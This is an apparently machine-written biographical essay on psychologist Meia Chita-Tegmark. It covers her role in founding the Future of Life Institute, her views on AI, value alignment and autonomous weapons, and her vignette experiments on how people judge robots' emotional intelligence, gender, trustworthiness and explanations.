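# Meia Chita-Tegmark: co-founding the Future of Life Institute and studying how people relate to robots

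## Who Meia Chita-Tegmark is and how the Future of Life Institute began

Meia Chita-Tegmark is a psychologist and one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence. She holds a master's degree in education from Harvard and a doctorate in developmental psychology from Boston University, according to *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, a short biography on the website of WISE, an education summit in Qatar. After her doctorate, she became a postdoctoral researcher in the Human-Robot Interaction Lab at Tufts University. In the FLI podcast episode *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (December 2019), she introduced herself as the institute's treasurer. As of 2026, she is its board secretary, according to her FLI staff profile, also titled *Meia Chita-Tegmark*.

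Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots perceive, communicate with and affect one another. Engineers in the field build the robots, while Chita-Tegmark works on what she called "the human end" in the 2019 podcast. Her work is mostly on robots that assist people in healthcare.

FLI works on a much larger subject, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This includes a collapse that some people survive but from which nobody could ever rebuild. It doesn't include a war, however terrible, from which civilisation recovers after a century.

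Chita-Tegmark began studying robots fairly late in her research. In *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, a Boston University laboratory profile from her student years, she described the role of social information in children's lives as the common theme of her work. At the time, she was studying how such information changes the way children cooperate and how aggressive behaviour changes their strategies in economic games. Before that, she had worked on social attention and language in children with autism. Her meta-analysis *Social attention in ASD* (2016) pooled data from 38 articles that used eye-tracking to compare people with autism spectrum disorder and typically developing people. Those with autism spent less time attending to social stimuli, with a mean effect size of 0.55 (moderate by psychologists' usual conventions). Having more than one person on screen affected their attention more than any other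 factor she tested.

It is unclear whether she still works at Tufts. She was a postdoctoral scholar there when she spoke at the University of Colorado in 2021, and FLI's current profile still lists her as working in the laboratory. But the Tufts Experimental College's *Instructor Spotlight*, an interview about a course she taught there on the adverse psychological effects of AI, puts the postdoctoral post in the past tense, and in it she calls herself "a researcher and an activist". The interview is probably the better guide, since staff profiles are often out of date.

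### From a workshop to an institute

Three of FLI's founders had collaborated on a 2011 conference of the Foundational Questions Institute: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and Chita-Tegmark's husband; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. By 2013 these three and Chita-Tegmark wanted to do more about existential risk, according to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR, 2017), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark and Tallinn attended its March 2013 workshop.

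That autumn the three got to know Boston's "rationality community", a group of people who met to practise clearer thinking. Many of them already worried about existential risk, and several had just moved into a shared house they called Citadel. One of the residents was Victoria Krakovna, a doctoral student who later joined the AI company DeepMind as a safety researcher. She met Tallinn and Tegmark when they visited the house, and became the fifth founder.

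CFAR published this history to show its own influence, so its causal claims are less reliable than its names and dates. Krakovna guessed that FLI would probably not have taken the form it did without the rationality community, though she thought some of the founders would most likely have started a project against existential risk anyway. Tegmark gave CFAR more credit, calling it "instrumental in the birth" of the institute, but neither can know what would have happened otherwise.

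Tegmark usually begins the story with a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about anything unless he put real effort into doing something about it. In the 2019 podcast he dated the resolution to 2014. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode named after the resolution (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he added that he had made the promise to his wife and gave the date as 1 January 2015. The 2015 date cannot be right if the resolution led to the founding of FLI, as he also said in that episode. FLI was most of a year old by then, and the conference that he also traced to the resolution opened the next day. The 2014 date fits. The one-year slip is trivial, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on small details in a story he has told many times.

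Among the founders, Tegmark was the one who got things started. Wiblin suggested to him in 2022 that his talent lay in getting projects going and persuading others that they could act, and Tegmark half agreed, describing himself as "a doer". Tallinn was already giving money to several organisations that worked on existential risk. Aguirre brought experience from the 2011 conference and went on to lead FLI's policy work on AI. Krakovna brought in and coordinated volunteers, who did much of the work of setting up the organisation in 2014 and planning its first big conference, with Citadel as their hub. They came from the rationality community, universities and groups in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Chita-Tegmark brought psychology, which she did not at first consider much of a contribution.

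Sources give different dates for the founding of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). CFAR dates it to March 2014, while FLI's *Our history* dates it to May, in a single entry that also covers the launch event at MIT. Most likely, the founders formed the organisation in March and launched it publicly in May, and FLI later combined the two events.

The launch took place on Saturday 24 May 2014, at seven in the evening, in an MIT auditorium. It was a panel discussion under the title "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", and the moderator was Alan Alda, the actor and science communicator. Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, listed the speakers with their topics:

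- George Church, a Harvard geneticist, on synthetic biology
- Ting Wu, also a Harvard geneticist, on personal genetics
- Andrew McAfee of MIT's Center for Digital Business, on the wealth and the inequality that digital machines bring
- Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, on near-term AI and autonomous weapons
- Jaan Tallinn, on AI in the long term

AI had two of the five places. Tallinn was the only founder on the panel, and none of the speakers was a psychologist.

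### Puerto Rico and the first grants

FLI had narrowed its attention to AI by its next large event, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) put attendance at about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. In the podcast *FLI 2016* (Future of Life Institute, 2016), Aguirre recalled that before the conference, tiny communities were thinking about the long-term impact of AI, they hardly talked to each other, and there was no funding for research. Tegmark wanted to move the conversation, in his words, "from worrying to working", by getting people to stop arguing over how afraid to be and agree on research that could start straight away.

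The meeting produced an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, and a detailed list of research priorities, which the letter endorsed. Conn wrote that essentially everyone at the conference had signed the letter by the end. Attendees of a conference on the future of AI were already likely to be sympathetic, so the later signatures are stronger evidence of support. CFAR counted over 8,000 signatories by January 2017, including Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research.

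At the end of the conference, Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift for AI safety research, which FLI would hand out as grants. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, added $1.2 million. FLI received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July 2015 named 37 winning teams, who would share $7 million in the first round, an average of roughly $190,000 each. A later Future of Life Institute page on the same round, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the same number of winners but a total of $6.5 million. The gap may just be the difference between money promised and money paid.

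The winning projects in the first round extended beyond computer science. AI Impacts, a forecasting project, proposed to estimate when AI might match human abilities, in part by comparing the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers. Another team proposed simple mathematical models of a "corrigible" agent, an AI system with no incentive to resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. The Hastings Center planned three workshops to bring together scholars who were working on machine ethics in separate fields without knowing of each other. The round also funded a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work, with economists and sociologists as well as technologists. None of these four projects proposed psychological research.

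### Her share of the founding

The fullest personal account of the institute's founding is by Chita-Tegmark's husband, in "The Tale of the FLI Team", the epilogue to his book *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017). According to SuperSummary's study guide, *Life 3.0*, it follows his own path, from a visit to the London Science Museum that moved him deeply to his resolve to work on AI safety, his meeting with Musk and the conference. People who retell the story tend to simplify it further. The study guide names only Chita-Tegmark and Krakovna as his co-founders, omitting Tallinn and Aguirre. Wiblin and Harris wrote in their introduction that Tegmark "founded" the institute and mentioned no one else, though CFAR named all five founders.

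Tegmark shared credit in the book, dedicating it to the FLI team, "who made everything possible", and thanking his wife for her support and for commenting on drafts of the whole text. She presumably read the founding story before it was published, which is some reason to trust its outline, but this doesn't help establish which jobs she did.

Chita-Tegmark is recorded at the CFAR workshop in March 2013, among the Boston rationalists that autumn, and on the list of founders, but specific tasks are credited to her only after the founding period. Conn credited her with five articles for the Huffington Post in 2015, one of them about a workshop that FLI had organised at Google that June. By 2019 she was treasurer, had a say in many decisions about projects, and was spending most of her FLI time on the website and outreach. The launch, the Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and the choice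 of grants are credited to FLI as a whole or to "our board members", with a few exceptions such as Krakovna's work with the volunteers.

That omission is weak evidence about how much she did, because Conn's review of 2015 is mostly a log of talks, panels, interviews and articles. Someone who spent the year on budgets or guest lists would hardly appear in it. Chita-Tegmark may have done a great deal of such work or very little.

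In the Future of Life Institute's *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, an undated question-and-answer profile, she credited her husband with sparking her interest in intelligence, "biological or artificial", and her enthusiasm for activism. She was the only person in the group with a background in the social sciences, and for some time she saw this as an obstacle to contributing anything useful. She later came to see it as a perspective the group needed.

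The factual part of her account is correct. The other founders were two physicists, a software engineer and a doctoral student heading for a career in machine learning. Her own word is the only evidence for her doubts, but people do not usually invent a period of feeling superfluous at an organisation they helped to found. The doubts also make sense for early 2015, when the urgent task, as FLI saw it, was to get AI researchers to take safety seriously, and a developmental psychologist had no obvious standing with them.

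Within two years the institute was asking for people with her background in social science. Tegmark wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) that the community working on beneficial AI "needs to extend into the social sciences" if AI was to improve human wellbeing as well as run reliably. Chita-Tegmark had made much the same case on FLI's podcast in December 2016. She may have persuaded him, but the only evidence is that the two statements came close together.

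All five founders still sit on the board in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page lists 38 staff, 20 of whom work on policy. That September, FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments and several other bodies, where ministers called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. It also partnered with Florida's state agencies that year to protect families from harmful AI companion apps.

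## Her outreach work and her stated views on technology and risk

Chita-Tegmark has explained her views on technology mainly on the Future of Life Institute's own podcast, in end-of-year episodes from 2016, 2017 and 2019 and in a longer conversation in February 2018. Her colleagues interviewed her, and none of them pressed her hard. The institute also cut the recordings. Ian Rusconi, who edited the show, said in the 2019 episode that the finished version could be half as long as the original conversation. The absence of a subject from an episode is therefore weak evidence that she had no view on it.

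### Whether AI will make people happy

In January 2016 Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, held a conference on the future of AI at New York University (NYU). In *The Future of AI*, Tegmark (2016) reported optimism there about how fast AI was moving and the good it could do. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast that December, Chita-Tegmark recalled that Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on human judgment, had asked whether human-level AI would make people happy. She said the question "left the whole audience in silence". Kahneman had studied how badly people predict what will make them happy, a problem that an AI would not fix by giving them exactly what they asked for.

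She and Tegmark took up a similar question in October, in a joint talk at another NYU conference, on the ethics of AI. In their abstract (NYU, 2016), they asked what we do want and what we should "want to want", rather than the usual question of how to make advanced AI do what we want. They promised one answer from physics and another from psychology. In *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*, FLI's report on the conference, Conn (2016) quoted Tegmark's remark that people with no clue what they want are less likely to get it, but did not quote Chita-Tegmark.

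Chita-Tegmark talked on the December podcast about the people who use technology, while her colleagues spent most of it on safety papers, new research groups and nuclear weapons. She wanted to know how technology changes people, how ready they are for it and whether it is good for their psychological wellbeing. She also worried that psychological biases might be clouding the judgment of the people who build it about what they were making.

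She wanted research on these matters in 2017, and she called for more social scientists to do it. She asked how workers could keep their psychological wellbeing if AI displaced large numbers of them, as many people predicted. She also asked whether the elderly or the poor would be left behind, and how that would affect everyone else. Her other questions were how much people should engage with technology, when they should withdraw from it, and whether privacy could survive, because a product that adapts to each user has to know a lot about that user.

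These questions are broad, and a social scientist would have to narrow each one before designing a study. Chita-Tegmark made it her New Year's resolution to help answer them. Her own research on assistive robots is much more relevant to wellbeing and the elderly than to jobs or privacy.

She was more confident about outreach. She said that information can change people's beliefs, attitudes and behaviour, and gave the Future of Life Institute's web apps about nuclear weapons as an example. According to the institute's review of 2016, one of them mapped 1,100 places that the United States had listed as nuclear targets in 1956. A map like that can teach people something, but behaviour is harder to change, and she offered no evidence that the apps had changed it.

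### A psychologist's view of value alignment

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system's goals and actions to match what people intend and value. Most people working on it in 2017 were computer scientists. That December, Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry, a project manager at FLI with a background in philosophy, brought philosophers, political scientists and psychologists together with AI researchers for a workshop in Long Beach, California. Perry (2017), in *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop*, argued that even with a complete technical solution, people would still have to decide whose values an AI should follow and who gets a say in choosing them.

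Chita-Tegmark ran the session on near-term problems, such as bias, privacy and autonomous vehicles. It included short talks on how AI could manipulate people and on AI and social equity. Tegmark ran the session on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

The disciplines did not understand each other very well. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018), she recalled a roboticist telling the ethicists, "I really want you ethics people to just tell me what to implement." The ethicists wanted the engineers to explain which ethical problems they thought they had. Perry was struck that the group could not agree even on the minimum conditions for safely deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work.

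Chita-Tegmark's main objection to the technical approach was that people are a poor source of information about their own values. She pointed out that they may not have access to their own preferences, and that choosing between competing preferences takes impulse control. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, which she described as rewarding an AI when a human approves of what it has done. That description is closer to training on human feedback, since inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behavior, but her objection applies to both methods. Someone who means to save money but keeps spending it gives a machine misleading evidence by spending, and may also give misleading feedback by approving of whatever feels good at the time.

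Chita-Tegmark did not think it would be enough for an AI to learn someone's values perfectly. People often know what they value but fail to act on it, so she wanted AI to help them become more moral as well as do what they wanted. This hope is in tension with a danger she had raised two months earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017). There she borrowed the word "enfeeblement" from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to describe how people lose abilities when they hand mental work over to machines. Moral judgment could be one of those abilities. Whether an AI strengthens or weakens it probably depends on whether the AI makes people do the reasoning themselves, like a tutor, or does it for them, like a calculator. Chita-Tegmark did not say how to make sure that AI strengthens it.

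Perry went further, saying he was not sure what the point of keeping human control would be if AI systems became more ethical and compassionate than people. She agreed that control would "probably" matter less in that case. Until then she thought it very important, because people should not take themselves out of the loop before testing a system and making sure it does what they intended. So she values human control as a safeguard rather than for its own sake. Neither of them discussed the hard part, which is how anyone would establish that an AI had become more moral than the people examining it.

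Chita-Tegmark said that people had built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the planet and had been an existential risk to every other species. She said AI would add a new agent that was autonomous and more intelligent than its makers, and she saw value alignment as the safeguard against this risk.

She was most frightened by how quickly AGI might come. She said she kept asking Tegmark whether anything in the laws of physics might make AGI hard to build, and he and other physicists kept telling her no. Evolution took a very long time to produce intelligence, but she thought this was because it had other things to optimise, such as energy use and body size. This is a good argument that AGI is possible but a poor one that it will come quickly, since the laws of physics also allowed aeroplanes in the Middle Ages, centuries before anyone built one. She gave no date for AGI and no probability of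 catastrophe in that conversation or in FLI's end-of-year episodes.

Chita-Tegmark was hopeful about AI because people are the ones making it. Russell likes to ask what humanity would do if aliens sent word that they would arrive in 50 years. Chita-Tegmark thought the comparison missed people's ability to decide what kind of AI to build, since they could not redesign the aliens. That is true of humanity as a whole, but it is less comforting for any one laboratory or government, which may expect a rival to build the AI anyway. In the same conversation, Perry named this kind of race as one of the biggest obstacles to safe AI.

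Chita-Tegmark wanted funders to support interdisciplinary projects, and universities to teach ethics and psychology to engineers and AI to social scientists. She and a friend had tried to count the interdisciplinary courses on AI's effects on society and found "about five or six" in the world. That is almost certainly an undercount, since universities had taught computer ethics for decades. She later helped fill the gap with her own course at Tufts.

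### The case against autonomous weapons

By 2019 the website was one of Chita-Tegmark's main concerns at FLI, but Kirsten Gronlund, the editorial director, ran it day to day, along with the newsletter and social media. In the 2019 episode, Gronlund conceded that visitors found the site hard to use and said she was looking forward to a redesign. Chita-Tegmark presumably set the direction, though she gave no details of her role.

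In that episode she said she would like to see technologies "used for nurture and care rather than power and manipulation". When Perry asked what she hoped would come of her work, she said she daydreamed about utopias in which people are cared for and inspired. She said this was why she opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack. In a world with such weapons, she said, human lives would have little value, killing would be anonymous, and people's moral compass would likely be badly damaged.

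Many opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons argue that machines might behave better than soldiers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* gives the strong form of this argument, that autonomous weapons would commit fewer atrocities than people do and that developing them might even be a moral duty. A machine does not panic or take revenge. If it could also distinguish combatants from civilians more reliably than a frightened young soldier can, it would save some civilian lives.

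Chita-Tegmark's point about cheap lives holds up fairly well against this. The reply addresses civilian deaths per attack, but the total also depends on the number of attacks. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths per attack, but armies attacked three times as often because attacks were cheap and put none of their own soldiers at risk, civilian deaths would rise by half. Nobody knows what the real numbers would be. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who worked on the issue for FLI, added in the same episode that one operator could launch a great many of these weapons at once, which could turn them into weapons of mass destruction.

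If anything, precision makes anonymous killing worse, because a drone that can pick out one face in a crowd is as useful to an assassin as to a careful army. FLI had dramatised this in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about small drones that murder people. Tegmark said it had drawn over forty million views. Assassins would ignore a law requiring armies to keep records of every autonomous attack.

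Her claim about moral damage is the one closest to her profession, and she gave the least support for it. For more than a century, artillery crews and bomber pilots have killed people they could not see, so distance alone is not new. Handing over the decision itself might make people more willing to order killing, and a psychologist could test that, at least with hypothetical orders. Soldiers might also suffer less if they no longer had to kill anyone themselves. But she was describing a hope in a few sentences, and it would be unfair to judge them as a finished argument.

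### A workshop with wine

Earlier in 2019 the Tegmarks had invited people from both sides of this argument to their house. Some had said publicly that the world needs lethal autonomous weapons, and others had called for a ban. The guests had to write down any measures they could all agree would reduce the risk of terrorism or destabilising events from the technology. Tegmark had thought they might hand back a blank page. He served plenty of wine and said that meeting at home made it easier to put social pressure on the guests to be nice to each other. Chita-Tegmark called the workshop an "emotional roller coaster" and chose it as her highlight of the year.

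The guests agreed on a policy roadmap and published it in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Javorsky said it had four components: the role a moratorium might play, areas for research, ways to stop the weapons spreading and ways to avoid unintended escalation. Tegmark counted five sets of recommendations. The two also differed on the moratorium in a way that would matter to any opponent of a ban signing the roadmap. Tegmark listed it as a recommendation, while Javorsky described it as having a "potential role".

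*A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019) first lists the legal, moral and strategic problems that these weapons raise, then accepts the other side's main premise, that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to non-combatants. That concession probably helped the guests agree. The task probably helped too, because hardly anyone wants terrorists to have autonomous drones, and the guests did not have to settle whether armies should have them. Still, they published an agreement, which most debates on the subject have not produced.

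Chita-Tegmark said she was committed to stopping the development of lethal autonomous weapons, but development has since gone ahead. According to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, more than a dozen countries are working on highly capable versions, and armies already use such weapons in some conflicts. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as proof that they are no longer science fiction. States have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes growing dissatisfaction with the slow pace of those talks. States can still agree to limit the weapons' use, and the 2026 forum in New York that FLI co-sponsored was an attempt to start negotiations.

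### Hope, pessimism and growing concern

In her question-and-answer profile for the Future of Life Institute, Chita-Tegmark wrote that "people and their psychology" made her both hopeful and very pessimistic about the future. This fits what she had said the year before, since the people who cannot say what they want, or act on it when they can, also decide what to build.

In the profile, she also advises women who want to enter the field to "be brave." The world belongs to women too, she wrote, and they can't let men alone shape it. FLI probably published the profile as part of Women for the Future, a 2019 campaign that Gronlund described as an effort to highlight women who work on existential risk and draw more women into the field. The profile does not name the campaign, but its question about advice for women fits that purpose.

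Chita-Tegmark found her work "often gloomy" because she spent her FLI time on existential risk and her research time on disorders that affect people's social lives. She hoped one day to study people with exceptional gifts, such as extreme altruists or the extremely happy. She also wanted to find a technology that had made a good experience better, whereas most of the technologies she studied were meant to fix a problem.

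For her later talks, at the WISE summit and at the University of Colorado's Conference on World Affairs in 2021, the organisers published biographies of her but no account of what she said. It is also unclear whether she signed FLI's best-known open letters: the two from 2015 on AI research and on autonomous weapons, the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the 2025 statement against building superintelligence. She may well have, but co-founding FLI doesn't establish that she did, and her podcast interviews all predate the 2023 and 2025 statements.

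Her course at Tufts, "Social AI and Human Relationship", is about AI designed to act like a person and to influence how people feel and behave. Her teaching has also returned to the privacy question she raised in 2016. In an earlier interview with the Tufts Experimental College, she described students who had adapted the idea of carbon credits to personal data, to discourage companies from selling what they collect about their users.

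She sounds more worried in her later, undated interview with the Tufts Experimental College than she did in 2016. That year, she called herself "very excited" about how the conversation on AI was developing, but she was speaking on a podcast about the year's highlights, a topic that invites optimism. In the Tufts interview, she said that "increasing concern" had defined her relationship with AI. Her worries ranged from the subtle ways it can erode people's humanity to the risk that it could threaten the survival of the species.

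She had also begun to wonder whether AI was replacing her as a teacher. She answered that she could still offer empathy by listening to students, seeing their potential and encouraging them, and that "No AI can do that yet." Whether this is true depends on what she meant by empathy. Chatbots already produce encouraging words and attentive feedback. If she meant actually caring about the student, "yet" concedes too much, because better feedback from a machine would not show that it cares.

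She suggested that students who were forming relationships with AI ask themselves why they had chosen an AI over a person for the role, and what they might lose by doing so. This is sensible advice for students on a campus full of their peers, but it helps less when there is no person to choose, as with many of the patients and older people engineers design companion robots for.

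## Experiments on how people judge robots and their explanations

Chita-Tegmark's experiments at Tufts mostly study the first impressions people form within a few minutes of reading about a robot or watching one on video. She ran them with Matthias Scheutz, who heads the Human-Robot Interaction Lab, and several other colleagues. Most are vignette experiments, in which each participant reads or watches a randomly assigned version of a scene and then gives judgments. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in average ratings between versions most likely comes from the detail that changed.

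*Gender Effects in Perceptions of Robots and Humans with Varying Emotional Intelligence* (Chita-Tegmark, Lohani and Scheutz, 2019) includes an office scene in which a supervisor tells Bob off for overriding his colleague Peter and sending the team the wrong coordinates. After the supervisor leaves, Bob says he messed up and doesn't know what to do. In one version, Peter kindly points out that this is their first mistake, asks what happened and offers to help the next time Bob feels overwhelmed. In the other, Peter tells Bob to fix it and says he can't pick up Bob's slack.

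Peter is a man in half of the videos and a robot in the other half. The researchers also filmed the scene with a female cast and the same dialogue, with Bob becoming Jessica and Peter becoming Katie. That made eight versions, and each participant watched one. The robot was a PR2, a bulky machine with a head, a torso and two arms. The same machine played Peter and Katie, with only its name and synthetic voice changed.

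Participants then rated Peter or Katie on 24 statements, such as "Understands people's emotions", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much so). The average rating measured the colleague's perceived emotional intelligence. Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, understand and respond well to one's own and other people's emotions.

### Kind robots, cold robots and gender

The 197 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They rated the kind colleague far higher than the cold one, and the choice of reply accounted for about 44% of the variation in ratings. Whether the colleague was a human or a robot made no detectable difference (p = .86).

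The result is solid but unsurprising, because the researchers made the two replies as different as they could. It is also weaker evidence about emotional intelligence than the scale's name suggests. The questionnaire's Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to different items move together, was 0.99 out of 1. Participants mostly judged whether the colleague was nice and hardly separated the ability to notice feelings from the ability to manage them. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues acknowledged that a single short scene probably left little room for nuance.

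Gender had a much smaller effect, accounting for about 4% of the variation. Participants rated the male colleagues, both human and robot, higher in emotional intelligence (p = .005), although earlier research had found that women tend to score higher and that people expect them to. To check whether the voices were responsible, the researchers showed another 197 people the scene as silent text slides, with photographs of the two colleagues at the start. These participants also rated the male colleagues higher, by a slightly larger margin.

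The researchers propose that people expect more warmth from women, so they judge a cold woman more harshly and a kind man more favorably. To test whether people have this expectation, they asked 100 new participants to read the scene without names or pictures and rank six names by how likely each was to belong to the assistant. Participants thought male names were more likely when the assistant was cold and female names were more likely when it was kind, whether the assistant was a human or a robot.

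People hold the stereotype and extend it to machines, but it is less clear that this caused Katie's lower ratings, because the researchers changed the gender of the entire cast at once. Whenever the robot was called Katie, the person it was consoling or scolding was Jessica. Participants may have thought it worse to be cold to Jessica than to Bob, which would lower Katie's ratings whatever they expected of female robots. The text version has the same flaw. Testing a robot called Katie with Bob would have let the researchers separate the two explanations.

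The paper nevertheless suggests that designers give a female voice to robots that show emotional intelligence, since a male one might disappoint in the long run, and a male voice to robots in delicate situations where they could blunder. The effect is too small to support this advice, and nobody in these experiments knew a robot for longer than one scene. Following the advice would also mean catering to the stereotype.

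The follow-up, *The Interplay between Emotional Intelligence, Trust, and Gender in human-robot interaction* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020), examined trust through a series of vignette studies. The researchers varied the robot's emotional intelligence, its gender, and how reliable and capable it was. People trusted the emotionally intelligent robot more (p < .001), and the gender stereotypes extended to trust (p = .006). When the researchers varied only reliability and capability, they no longer found a gender effect (p = .103). They described the effect as having disappeared, which is a bit strong, since a non-significant result does not show that an effect is zero.

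Two of their other findings are more useful because they concern the method. People trusted the robot more when they read its words than when they heard its voice (p = .024). The researchers had predicted the reverse, thinking a voice would make the robot feel more present, and later suggested that people had expected a more expressive, human-sounding voice. People also trusted the robot more if they had filled in the emotional intelligence questionnaire first (p = .022). Any trust score from this kind of study therefore depends partly on the medium and the order of the questions.

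### How a robot's report changes the view of a patient

A socially assistive robot helps a person through social contact, such as talk or encouragement, rather than physical work. Most research on these robots is about the patients who use them. In *Effects of Assistive Robot Behavior on Impressions of Patient Psychological Attributes*, Chita-Tegmark, Ackerman and Scheutz (2019) asked whether a robot can change what other people think of the patient.

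This could matter a lot in practice. The paper cites an experiment in which doctors were almost three times as likely to recommend intensive care for a hypothetical patient described as upbeat and courageous as for one described as sad and discouraged. When asked what mattered in such decisions, doctors ranked emotional state as important only 6% of the time.

In the vignette, a health care provider notices that a patient uses a robot to keep track of a medication schedule and an exercise routine and, with the patient's permission, asks for a report. One version of the report focuses on how faithfully the patient has followed the treatment plan, and the other on the patient's needs and choices regarding it. The patient misses the same number of pills and exercise sessions in both. The text appeared on screen as if someone were typing it, and it did not describe the robot or the patient.

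After excluding people who failed a reading check, the researchers had 188 participants, again from Mechanical Turk. These are the average ratings, all on scales from 0 to 4:

| | Report on the plan | Report on the patient's needs and choices | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's emotional intelligence | 1.17 | 1.53 | .003 |
| Trust in the robot | 1.80 | 1.97 | .18 |
| Willingness to use such a robot | 2.15 | 2.33 | .32 |
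| Impression of the patient | 1.53 | 1.93 | < .001 |

The largest effect was on ratings of the patient, which covered qualities such as honesty, competence and self-discipline. The kinder report raised these ratings by 0.40 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a few changed sentences. But at 1.93, they were still just below the middle of the scale.

Chita-Tegmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with 254 people and three new settings, involving a weight-loss client, a dance student and a volunteer firefighter in training. The robot's wording again changed people's impressions overall (p < .001). The dance student's rating rose from 1.54 to 2.04 and the firefighter's from 1.49 to 1.92, but the weight-loss client's rose only from 1.76 to 1.87, which could easily be chance. The researchers wondered whether people already sympathise with dieters because they have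 failed at diets themselves.

They called it remarkable that a robot could have this influence when its language is scripted and has no beliefs or attitudes behind it. The experiment can't support that point, because no version had a nurse giving the same report. Readers may have responded to the wording and hardly noticed who was speaking. A report about someone's choices also arguably tells the listener more than a list of lapses, since a person who skipped a session for a reason looks different from one who just skipped it.

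Despite these objections, the practical lesson still holds that whoever writes a robot's reports also affects the reputation of the person they describe. It is still unknown how strong the effect would be on professionals. The participants were laypeople who knew nothing else about the patient, while a doctor would see the patient in person and might have years of notes.

### A robot that explains its choices

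People may also want a robot to explain why it did something, especially when it could not follow all of its rules. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) describe software they wrote to give such explanations in ordinary English. Chita-Tegmark was the fourth of five authors and probably worked on the test with human raters rather than the logic.

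In their example, a robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot has enough money for only one. It has a rule to leave the shop with everything the person wants, and a higher-priority rule never to leave with anything it has not paid for.

The robot scores each possible plan by counting the objects for which the plan breaks each rule. The score can be written as a pair, with the number of objects taken without paying first and the number of missing objects second. Buying only the glasses scores (0, 1), taking both objects and paying for one scores (1, 0), and leaving with nothing scores (0, 2). The rule against stealing has priority, so the robot compares the second numbers only when the first are equal, and no number of missing objects can justify a theft. Buying only the glasses therefore ties with buying only the watch as the best plan.

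The explanations come from the same scores. When someone asks why the robot did something, the software first checks that the robot did it, and then whether it could have done otherwise. If it could, the software works out an alternative plan and compares it with what the robot did. When asked why it did not leave with everything, the robot answers that it could have, but this would have broken more important rules. If the person keeps asking, the robot describes the theft it would have committed and says this is worse than coming home without the watch. When asked why it bought the glasses, it says buying the watch would have been just as good.

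The researchers tested these explanations on 89 people from Mechanical Turk, who each read five short dialogues. One group read the full explanations. Another read curt replies the researchers wrote by hand, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules." A third group got the same content as the full explanations, but with the logical formulas translated almost word for word, so the rule against stealing became "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

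Participants found the full explanations easier to understand than either alternative, and said they had a better idea of how the robot made decisions (p ≤ .001 for every comparison). The full explanations also earned more trust than the word-for-word formulas (p = .004), but their lead over the curt replies fell just short of significance (p = .060). Kasenberg and colleagues still counted their prediction about trust as confirmed in both comparisons. The comparison with the curt replies is the one that matters, because nobody would sell a robot that talks in formulas. Fuller explanations may increase trust, but it would take a larger study to settle the question.

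These explanations are accurate because the robot's decision and its account of the decision come from the same calculation. The raters could not see this. They saw only the dialogue, so they would presumably have trusted an equally clear made-up explanation just as much.

### What a trust score measures

All the trust results so far come from questionnaires. *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), which Chita-Tegmark wrote with Theresa Law, Nicholas Rabb and Scheutz, examines whether people think the items in such questionnaires apply to robots at all. Participants read about a robot and rated it on items from several trust questionnaires. They could also answer that an item did not apply to this robot, or to robots in general.

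People who read about a non-humanoid robot helping with a fire evacuation marked several items as not applicable, including "This robot is principled". In a second study, with a humanoid robot that played a game, the share of "not applicable" answers changed, even for items that people had said did not apply to robots in general. Opinions about robots in general should not depend on which robot someone has just read about, so one example can apparently shift people's ideas of what a robot can be.

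Most questionnaires don't let people say that a question makes no sense, so those who think so have to choose a number anyway. Suppose half of a group gives a robot 5 out of 5 for being principled, and the other half thinks the word doesn't apply and chooses 3. The average is 4, which looks like general mild agreement, though nobody in the group mildly agrees. *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* found that overall trust scores held up well despite such answers, so comparing total scores between two groups is fairly safe. It is much less safe to conclude from a few items that people find a robot sincere or benevolent.

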